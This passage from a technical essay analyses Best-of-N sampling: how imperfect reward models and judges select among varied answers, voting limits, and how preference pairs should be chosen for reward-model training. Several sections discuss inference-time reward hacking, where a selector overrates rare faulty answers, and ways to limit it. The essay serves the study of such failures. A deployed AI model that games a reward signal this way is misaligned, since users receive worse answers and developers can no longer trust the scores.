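To match ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens, a method that needs c times as many tokens per answer must therefore make success about c times as likely. PlanSearch used 1,428 tokens per program and ordinary sampling used 244, so c was 5.9. PlanSearch still did better once about 10,000 tokens were available per problem, enough for 7 PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary ones. For SemDiD, c is nearly 9, and its published gains of 1.4 to 5.2 points don't show whether it would beat ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens.

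## Does the answer that a reward model selects get better too?

The formula for the expected best of N assumed that the selector measures quality without error. Real selectors make mistakes, and a small change to the formula shows how much those mistakes reduce the value of variety.

### The formula for an imperfect selector

Suppose again that the qualities of a model's answers are normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and within-prompt spread $\sigma$. Suppose the selector's scores are normal too, and let r be the correlation between score and true quality among answers to the same prompt. If $W_i$ is the score of answer i, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its quality is

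$$q_i = \mu + \sigma\big(r W_i + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon_i\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of quality that the score misses. The selector returns the answer with the largest W, which averages $m_N$. Since $\varepsilon$ has no influence on the choice, it still averages zero in the returned answer. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{selected}}] = \mu + r\,\sigma\, m_N.$$

With r = 1 this is the expected best of N, and with r = 0 it is the quality of a single draw. For values of r in between, recovery (the share of the possible gain that the selector achieves) equals r.

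A method that widens the spread by $\Delta\sigma$ and lowers the mean by $\delta$ now helps only if $r\, m_N \Delta\sigma > \delta$. With 16 draws, widening the spread by 0.2 improves the returned answer's quality by 0.35 if the selector is perfect, but by only 0.095 if $r$ is 0.27. If the method also lowers average quality by 0.1, the best answer in the set still improves by 0.25, but the answer returned when $r$ is 0.27 gets worse by about 0.005.

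### How well do selectors rank answers to the same prompt?

The value of 0.27 comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The benchmark had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, from two Llama models and two sets of instructions. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference labels from an earlier dataset.

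Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain and picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the labels, and detecting them raises a judge's overall correlation. Only the remaining 19% matters for Best-of-N, because it chooses among answers to the same prompt.

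GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When answers tie for the highest score, a program has to choose between them at random.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
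| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, so the simple formula fits these judges well despite the ties. The table also shows that 0.27 is not a fixed limit. With GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.70 and 16 draws, widening the spread by 0.2 would add 0.25, more than offsetting a 0.1 fall in the average.

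Trained reward models can also be poor at ranking answers to the same prompt. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers per prompt and compared the rankings of three small reward models with those of a more accurate one. The average rank correlation was 0.32 to 0.40.

Bad candidates can inflate recovery. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. Suppose three answers have quality 0.7, a fourth has 0.8, and the judge can't distinguish between them. The answer it selects has an average quality of 0.725, the same as a random choice, so recovery is zero. If the developer adds an answer of quality 0, which the judge always avoids, the random average drops to 0.58 and recovery rises to 66%, but users still get 0.725 on average.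 A sampling method that increases variety by adding obviously bad answers would therefore raise recovery without improving the answers users get.

### Can a wider spread make the selector more accurate?

So far we have assumed that r stays fixed as the spread changes. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since large differences are easier to see than small ones.

Landesberg tested this with 7,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5 saw both answers together and judged which was better, instead of scoring each separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this two-answer choice rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small quality gap and 94.1% of pairs with a large one.

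If the selector's score is the true quality plus random noise that doesn't depend on the spread, an r of 0.27 at a spread of 1.0 rises to 0.32 at a spread of 1.2. With 16 draws, the wider spread then adds 0.20 to the returned answer's quality, about twice the 0.095 it would add if r stayed at 0.27. A weak selector would still gain much less from the wider spread than a perfect one.

At the opposite end, a small pilot with several answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts had a recovery of only 2.2%, though the correlation over all answers was 0.70. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but its setup is closer to ordinary Best-of-N than that of the main benchmark, which mixed models and instructions.

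All this assumes that the noise stays the same. If the selector scores the new kinds of answers inaccurately, r can fall. A drop from 0.27 to 0.225 would cancel the benefit of widening the spread from 1.0 to 1.2.

Comparing answers in pairs is also less certain to help than the first result suggests. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery. In a stricter test with four candidates and a token limit, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once. Comparing every pair among sixteen candidates would also take 120 comparisons.

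### Voting and the modal ceiling

A vote doesn't use scores, so the formula with r doesn't apply to it. As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, the mode. Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \text{accuracy of the vote} = \Pr(\text{the most common answer to a problem is correct}).$$

In their log with 256 attempts per problem, coverage reached 88%. The vote reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then hardly changed.

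Variety among the wrong answers helps a vote because it splits the wrong votes, so the correct answer can win with less than half of the total. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of these problems, but the vote got more than twice as many right because of these splits.

Varied prompts can split the wrong votes further. Suppose prompts in style A lead to the correct answer 40% of the time and to a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, while prompts in style B are just as accurate but lead to a different wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough samples, voting picks a wrong answer under either style alone. If half the samples come from each style, the correct answer gets 40% of the votes and each of the two wrong answers gets 25%, so voting picks the correct answer.

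Mixing styles can also make the vote worse. If style A is right 55% of the time, style B is right 30% of the time, and both make the same mistake whenever they are wrong, the correct answer wins the vote when every sample uses style A. In an even mix, it gets 42.5% of the votes and loses. In both examples, sixteen samples would almost certainly include a correct answer with or without mixing, so measuring coverage wouldn't reveal these changes.

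Wang, Chen and colleagues raised coverage by varying their prompts, but they found no consistent improvement on MATH when a vote chose the answer. It is still unsettled whether more varied sampling can raise the modal ceiling. Bay and Yearick predict that it can and describe an experiment to test this, but they haven't run it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues reported gains when GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions, but they didn't measure the quality of a single returned answer. In mathematics, a problem counted as solved if any of the ten highest-scoring solutions was correct, which is closer to measuring coverage. In code, the model wrote ten tests and a program counted as correct if it passed at least one, which many incorrect programs could do.

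### Covering more approaches with average quality held fixed

The best evidence that variety improves the returned answer comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared sets of solutions that covered different numbers of approaches. Unlike most of the methods described so far, their comparison kept the average quality of the candidates fixed. GPT-5.2 wrote plans for 469 problems, and a smaller model wrote several solutions for each plan. The researchers then formed sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions, split equally among one, two or four plans.

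Since they picked the plans at random, the average solution was equally likely to be correct in every kind of set. For Best-of-N, they scored each step of a solution with a process reward model and gave the solution its lowest step score. The table shows how accuracy with 16 solutions changed when the set covered four plans instead of one.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Coverage | Vote | Best-of-16 |
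|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% → 86.2% | 58.1% → 64.9% | 67.0% → 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.3% → 77.0% | 45.0% → 57.4% | 46.5% → 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% → 89.2% | 65.2% → 71.6% | 72.6% → 78.8% |

For all three models, the returned answer improved slightly more than coverage did, so the benefit of the added variety wasn't lost when the reward model selected an answer. All the improvements from one plan to four were statistically significant.

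However, the comparison with one plan overstates the benefit of variety, because all 16 solutions in those sets followed one randomly chosen plan. In ordinary sampling, the model chooses an approach separately for each solution, and the base models that Lee and colleagues tested covered about two approaches in 16 correct solutions. The increase from two plans to four is therefore a better guide to what a developer could gain. It raised Best-of-16 accuracy by 1.8 points for Qwen, 3.5 for Llama and 2.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

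The gains were also smaller without help from a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own approaches, using four instead of one raised Best-of-16 accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With 4 or 8 solutions instead of 16, the gains were statistically significant but under two percentage points.

*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from outside mathematics, in translation. It compared independent translations with a sequence in which the model saw its earlier attempts and had to produce a better one. The translations in the sequence were more varied. A program picked one translation from each set, and its choice was then scored on other automatic measures. With few attempts, the translation picked from the sequence scored better on all of these measures.

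With 30 attempts, human annotators found the translation selected from the sequence more fluent and better in style than the one selected from the independent set, but less accurate. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because asking for a better version also improved the average translation in the first few rounds.

### When variety misleads a reward model

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a case in which coverage held steady while the answer the reward model selected got worse. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to sample solutions to 500 MATH problems at different temperatures. Best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, but coverage and voting accuracy stayed stable until the temperature passed about 0.9.

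The researchers attribute this to reward models overrating unusual mistakes. For each problem, they took the wrong solution with the highest score and counted how often its final answer occurred in the whole set of solutions. For most problems, it occurred fewer than five times. They argue that reward models learn from a limited range of solutions, so their scores are less reliable for solutions unlike any in the training data. A higher temperature produces more such solutions, and the researchers confirmed that wrong answers became more varied as the temperature rose.

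Scattered wrong answers thus help a vote, because answers that occur only once don't affect the result, but they give a reward model more chances to make a serious error. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. On easy problems the model generating solutions makes few mistakes, so any wrong answer is rare, including the one the reward model scores highest. A higher temperature may also have made the average solution worse without much changing the vote's accuracy.

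Distrusting every rare answer would mean rejecting correct answers on hard problems, where the correct answer is rare too. Li, Cao and colleagues grouped problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them and compared selectors on 128 solutions per problem. On the hardest group, which the model had solved at most once in ten attempts, a vote was right 5.3% of the time, compared with 17.3% and 21.8% for two reward models. On the easiest group, the vote was right 98.8% of the time and one of the reward models 88.3%.

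Over all 500 problems, that reward model scored 62.2%, below the vote's 65.4%, although Bay and Yearick expect real reward models to score between the modal ceiling and coverage.

One way to combine voting with reward-model scores is to add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and return the answer with the highest total. A wrong answer that occurs only once then wins only if its score exceeds the total for every other answer. In five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B, this weighted vote averaged 68.6%, compared with 65.2% for ordinary Best-of-N. The researchers' full method, which also starts new solutions from the opening steps of high-scoring ones and so deliberately limits variety, reached 76.8%. Removing this reuse of opening steps hurt accuracy more than removing the grouping of answers did. But the reuse also lets the reward model guide the writing of new solutions,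 so the gain may not come from the reduced variety.

### Over-optimization

If a few bad answers get extremely high scores, more draws may not help, even though the formula with r implies that they always do when r is positive. Such answers are too rare to change the correlation much, but Best-of-N returns one whenever it is drawn. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one kind of bad answer, which the language model writes 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one such answer appears is 7.7% among 16 answers, 27% among 64, and 72% among 256. If varying the prompts raises the rate to 2%, the chance among 16 answers rises to 28%, about the same as it was among 64 before. More variety can therefore do the same damage as a larger N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that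 the risk depends on both the number of draws and how often the model writes the faulty answer. The problem arises only when the reward model ranks some answers incorrectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for Best-of-N.

The usual reference for over-optimization is a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that true quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Later work has found the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used one reward model as the standard of true quality and trained weaker ones to imitate it. Over-optimization was worse when the weaker models had less training data or when the data contained wrong labels. Sometimes the quality of the returned answer fell from the second draw onwards, so a random choice would have been better.

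*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dubois and colleagues (2023) gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-N then got worse beyond just 16 samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound with one term for each side of this trade-off. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the model's ordinary answers, and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. Let C measure how hard good answers are to find. If there is a single best answer with probability p, C is 1/p. For large enough N, Best-of-N falls short of the best answer by at most a constant times

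$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as N grows because the set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because the set is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates. If we ignore the logarithm, the best N is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the bound at that N is proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$.

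The bound gives a rough estimate of how much extra reward-model error would cancel the benefit of more varied sampling. A sampling method that makes good answers twice as likely halves C. If its unfamiliar answers also raise the reward model's typical error by 41%, $\varepsilon^2$ doubles and the bound returns to its original value. The bound describes the worst case, so a developer might do better in practice, but it shows why a rise in coverage doesn't guarantee a better result. It also suggests checking the reward model on answers from the new sampling method as well as on ordinary ones.

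None of these studies varies the diversity of the candidates while holding their average quality fixed and measuring true quality as N grows. The temperature experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues comes closest, since it varies diversity and measures both coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer. Lee and colleagues controlled average quality, but they tested sets of at most 16 solutions, and Best-of-N was still improving at that size.

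### Selection rules that limit over-optimization

A developer can reduce N, but that makes the set less likely to contain a good answer. According to research cited in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using several reward models together helps but doesn't solve the problem. Other methods keep the whole set and change how the program chooses from it.

Soft Best-of-N picks at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, write the probability of returning answer i as

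$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r(x,y_j)}}.$$

A very large $\beta$ gives ordinary Best-of-N, and $\beta = 0$ gives a random choice. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 and fifteen others score 0.8. With $\beta = 10$, the program returns the top answer a third of the time. Choosing it less often helps if the reward model overrates it, but hurts if it really is the best answer. Aminian and colleagues find that the method helps most when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a modest benefit and no single value of $\beta$ that was best throughout.

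Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how much more likely any answer can become. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the average weight 1. The program then returns answers in proportion to their weights. Because scores have a maximum, so do the weights. If the largest possible weight is 10, a bad answer that the model writes 0.5% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of being the one returned, however large N is, whereas ordinary Best-of-256 could return it 72% of the time.

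Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than their method with the right $\beta$. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary Best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their method kept its gains. Developers still have to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on the reward model's error, which they usually don't know.

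Regularized Best-of-N deals with unusual answers most directly. Jinnai and colleagues subtract a penalty from each answer's score, equal to its average cosine distance from all the candidates multiplied by a constant:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\Big[r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d_{\cos}(y, y_j)\Big].$$

With a very large $\beta$, the program returns the most typical answer in the set, whatever its score. On a set of general instructions, the method beat ordinary Best-of-N in every combination of two language models and three reward models. The researchers measured success by the score from the more accurate reward model, not by human judgement. They had also used that reward model to choose $\beta$, while ordinary Best-of-N had no comparable setting to adjust.

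The penalty applies equally to new ideas and overrated mistakes. Suppose fifteen answers are all at distance 0.1 from one another and a sixteenth is at distance 0.4 from each of them. The average distance is 0.11 for an answer in the group and 0.375 for the unusual one, which must therefore score about $0.26\beta$ higher to win. This protects users if the unusual answer is a mistake that the reward model overrates, but the rule may also discard an unusual answer that is the only one to follow a successful approach. Methods such as SemDiD use extra computation to increase the distances that this rule penalises.

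## What does a reward model learn from varied candidates that it cannot learn from similar ones?

Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that reward models overrate unusual mistakes because they learn from too narrow a range of solutions. More varied training pairs might help, but they might also waste labels or lead the model to learn the wrong thing, depending on how the two answers in each pair differ. The Bradley-Terry model provides a way to calculate which pairs are worth labelling.

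### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as accuracy, length and politeness. Write $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. If $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between two answers, an annotator prefers the first with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$. The information that this comparison gives about the weights (statisticians call it Fisher information) is

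$$I(z) = p(1-p)\, z z^\top.$$

This is a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and more information makes the estimate of the weights more precise.

If both answers have the same value of a feature, that feature's entry in z is zero, and so are its row and column in the matrix. A dataset in which no pair differs in politeness therefore gives no information about the weight of politeness, however many pairs people label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove more generally that two sets of weights can't be told apart from the labels if they give every labelled pair the same score difference, because the labels are equally probable under both.

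A reward model cannot learn separate weights for features that always change together in its training pairs. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also longer, in proportion to how much more accurate it is, the labels determine only a combination of the weights on accuracy and length. A reward model with all its weight on length can then fit the data as well as one with all its weight on accuracy.

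With a single feature of weight 1, a pair that differs by d gives $d^2 p(1-p)$ units of information.

| Difference d | Chance that the annotator picks the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

A comparison gives the most information about the weight when the two answers differ by about 2.4. It takes about 176 comparisons at a difference of 0.1 to provide as much. At a difference of 6, the annotator nearly always picks the better answer, which is evidence that the weight is positive but gives little information about its size.

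Pairs of equal quality can be worth labeling when quality depends on several features, because the two answers can then be equally good for different reasons. Suppose one answer is 3 points more accurate, the other is 3 points clearer, and both features have weight 1. Annotators then split evenly, so $p(1-p)$ takes its highest value, 0.25. If the weight of clarity is already known, the comparison gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 units of information about the weight of accuracy. A pair that differs by 3 points in accuracy alone gives 0.41. In this model, the best pairs to label differ a lot in content and little in overall quality.

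### Near-duplicates and unreliable labels

Many pairs in preference datasets consist of two near-duplicate responses. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, drew 25 pairs from each of six datasets, and their three annotators classified 26 of the 150 pairs as paraphrases. If that rate is typical, a reward model can learn almost nothing from about a sixth of the labels in such datasets.

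The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Contrary to what the paper's abstract suggests, a reward model predicted these estimates about as well for paraphrases (a correlation of 0.63) as for other pairs (0.64). The correlation was lower for prompts that allow several correct answers (0.57) than for prompts with only one (0.80). However, this experiment tested a reward model that was already trained, and the harm from near-duplicates arises during training.

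People are also less consistent when they see little difference in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had rated it "slightly better". The researchers excluded the "slightly better" pairs when they tested their models.

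Leaving close calls out of training could be a mistake, because the factor $p(1-p)$ already allows for annotators who change their minds, and a close call between two very different answers is informative. Careless labels remove the most information from pairs with an obvious winner. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time and the reward model's training allows for this, the information at a difference of 0.1 falls from 0.0025 to 0.0020, but at a difference of 6 it falls from 0.09 to 0.004. The most informative difference drops from 2.4 to about 2.

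In an older experiment, described in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models separately on weak and strong preferences. They used HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic released. To measure the strength of each preference, they trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged how much higher these models scored the preferred answer than the rejected one. In one pair with a strength of 0.003, a user wanted a running routine, and both answers only asked what kind.

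The researchers then sorted the pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. They measured its accuracy on held-out pairs:

- Models trained on the weakest fifth of the data did worse than chance.
- Models trained on the next fifth, where strengths were close to zero, were right about half the time.
- Models trained on the remaining groups did much better, though the strongest tenth alone did not give the best result.

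The weakest fifth consisted mostly of mislabeled pairs rather than pairs of similar answers. Its strengths were negative, meaning the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, and reversing the labels made these pairs useful for training. In the held-out data, GPT-4's label matched the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 strongest.

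The second group is better evidence that a reward model learns little from near-ties. But strength measures the gap in score, so this group could have included both paraphrases and pairs of different answers that were about equally good overall. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of pairs, although the formula predicts that they differ greatly in value.

### When the better answer is too obvious

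The strongest pairs caused a different problem. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model only on the top tenth, its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its held-out loss rose. One of these pairs answered a user who asked for a singer's home address. One answer refused, and the other supplied an address. The pair had a strength of 9.16, which implies that annotators would prefer the refusal 99.99% of the time. In the one-feature example, a gap this large gives about a fiftieth of the maximum information.

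The researchers suggest that strong pairs contain simple patterns, from which a reward model learns features that don't generalize. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but not subtle ones about truthfulness.

This may be because several features change together. An obviously better answer is often more accurate, more polite and better laid out, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. The reward model can fit the data by using whichever feature is easiest to detect. If that feature is politeness or layout, the model can't reliably pick the accurate answer between two polite, well-laid-out ones, and Best-of-N often requires that sort of comparison.

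One remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha \log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so training always pushes the gap wider. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it. Smoothing considerably improved the reward models trained on the strongest pairs. It limits overconfidence, but it can't separate features that always occur together, which requires pairs where one occurs without the other.

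### Values that ordinary sampling leaves out

Some features hardly vary in the data because they hardly vary in language models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for the values that answers express in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers chose the other three so that two took opposite sides on some value and one was balanced.

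The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, diversity). People within every country differed widely on both.

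The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers calculated that these values matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure probably makes the default answers look worse than they are, because it leaves out every choice in which a participant preferred the default Llama answer. Participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between, all well above the 25% expected by chance. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and preferences remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

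The next test examined what annotators would see in a typical candidate set. Among four answers sampled at a temperature of 1, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time, averaged over the models. These figures measure coverage, except that an answer counts if it expresses the value rather than if it is correct. Coverage did not consistently rise with temperature across the three settings tested (0, 0.5 and 1).

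Asking for all four answers in a single prompt raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%. The prompt began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and didn't name any particular values. The paper calls this negatively-correlated sampling because including one type of answer makes another of the same type less likely.

Negative correlation can explain only part of the increase in coverage. If each answer on its own were still as likely to express a given value as before, spreading such answers perfectly over sets of four would multiply coverage by at most 1.46. Coverage could then rise from 15% to at most 22% for traditional values, and from 30% to at most 44% for survival values. The actual figures are higher, so the prompt must also have made answers expressing these values more common. This is useful because annotators need to see the options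 even if the model would seldom choose them by default.

### Three sources of candidates, four ways of training

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn a preference for each of the four values from different candidate sets. They took 5,463 training prompts and 608 test prompts from PRISM, the dataset of people's reactions to chatbots, and compared three sources of answers:

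- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at a temperature of 1
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- negatively-correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

GPT-4o acted as an annotator with a single value in mind and picked the answer that best expressed it. The program broke ties at random. The researchers adapted two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the same fine-tuning followed by DPO, and the same fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

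The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates among the six fine-tuned models (three methods, two sizes).

| Value to learn | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
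| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |

The paper describes this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. That description fits the results for traditional and survival values, although answers from 21 models had already taught some preference for survival values. The gains for secular-rational values were much smaller. Examples in the prompt worked well only for self-expression values. The negatively correlated examples did worse than those from 21 models in one case, steering the smaller model towards survival values (43% against 49%). This contradicts the paper's claim that they improved results for every method and value.

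The main result matches the prediction from the information matrix. If four candidates are equally secular, the judge's choice among them is random, and a reward model trained on random choices can't learn a preference for traditional answers.

The same judge labelled the data and evaluated the models, which makes the win rates harder to interpret. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge was about 86% accurate on one dimension and 78% on the other. The researchers reasonably argue that the comparison between sources is still fair because the judge was the same throughout, but a model could also have won by learning the judge's mistakes. Human raters might have seen smaller gains.

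The GRPO runs also differed in the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers raised it for models that collapsed into refusals, so some models trained on negatively correlated samples had more freedom to change. This can't explain all of the gain, because with the same penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 83% for traditional values with negatively correlated samples and 51% with independent ones.

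These tests all measured how the trained models behaved, and none trained a separate reward model. DPO comes closest, since it uses a form of the Bradley-Terry loss. For the smaller model and traditional values, DPO's win rate was 49% with independent samples, 56% with answers from 21 models and 81% with negatively correlated samples. A reward model would probably benefit similarly, but the experiment doesn't show how much better it would pick answers in Best-of-N.

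The researchers then built a public dataset, Community Alignment, from people's choices among such candidates. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For the first message in each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree instead of treating the disagreement as noise.

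### Answers from several models

In those tests, adding 20 more models helped less than changing the prompt for one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that studied varied prompts) found that mixing models can do harm. The study used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from several sources. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The abstract says that answers from several models improved these results, but the paper's tables don't show it.

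The source affected safety. After training on 10,000 safety-related prompts, the models received 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, averaged over the six models. The first measure counts answers that GPT-4o gave the worst harm score, and the second counts answers without a standard refusal phrase.

| Source of the training pairs | Judged harmful by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
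|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer preferred, model's own answer rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Best and worst from all 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 54% |

In the last three rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The paper concludes that a model learns safety best from its own answers. GPT-4o's judgements support this, but on the second measure the pool of 11 models gave the best result. The wider pool also beat the narrower one on both averages, so the evidence doesn't show that using more models is harmful in itself.

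Always preferring GPT-4o's answer works badly on both measures. Results were similar when the preferred answer always came from a larger open model, or was one that people had chosen in the original dataset. These labels depend on where the answer came from, and nobody checks whether it is the safer of the two. A simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to near zero within the first few training steps. A model can therefore fit the GPT-4o labels by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style.

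The researchers couldn't identify the features responsible. They tried three corrections on the pairs with human-chosen answers, where attacks had succeeded 51% of the time. Matching the average lengths brought the success rate to 49%, removing formatting marks to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance to 53%. Another possible explanation is that DPO works poorly when the model would rarely write the preferred answers itself. That would be a problem for training a policy but not for training a separate reward model, which only has to score answers.

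Across all the sources, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could distinguish preferred from rejected answers moderately well. This resembles the information curve, which peaks between pairs that are too alike and pairs in which the better answer is too obvious. But the sources also differed in who wrote the answers and how the researchers chose them, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

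### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a limited labelling budget can choose which pairs to label. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) made pairs of the kind that the formula favours. They wanted data on the differing preferences of 50 famous people, with GPT-4 standing in for each person, but ordinary sampling from a small model, Zephyr-7B, produced answers with nearly the same content. They therefore prompted the model to consider what different answers a user might expect, sampled 50 answers, and grouped them by their embeddings. From these they kept four varied answers that a general-purpose reward model rated about equally, so that a clear preference from GPT-4 was more likely to reflect the person's views than a difference in general quality.

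Driss and colleagues calculated how giving each comparison slightly more weight would change the reward model's loss on a small, trusted dataset, then adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. On held-out comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, this lowered the loss by 15%, to 0.578. The loss without weighting was therefore about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. These gains may be due more to relevant topics and reliable labels than to how much the answers differed.

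Zhao and Jun derive a rule for choosing the next pair before anyone has labelled it. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

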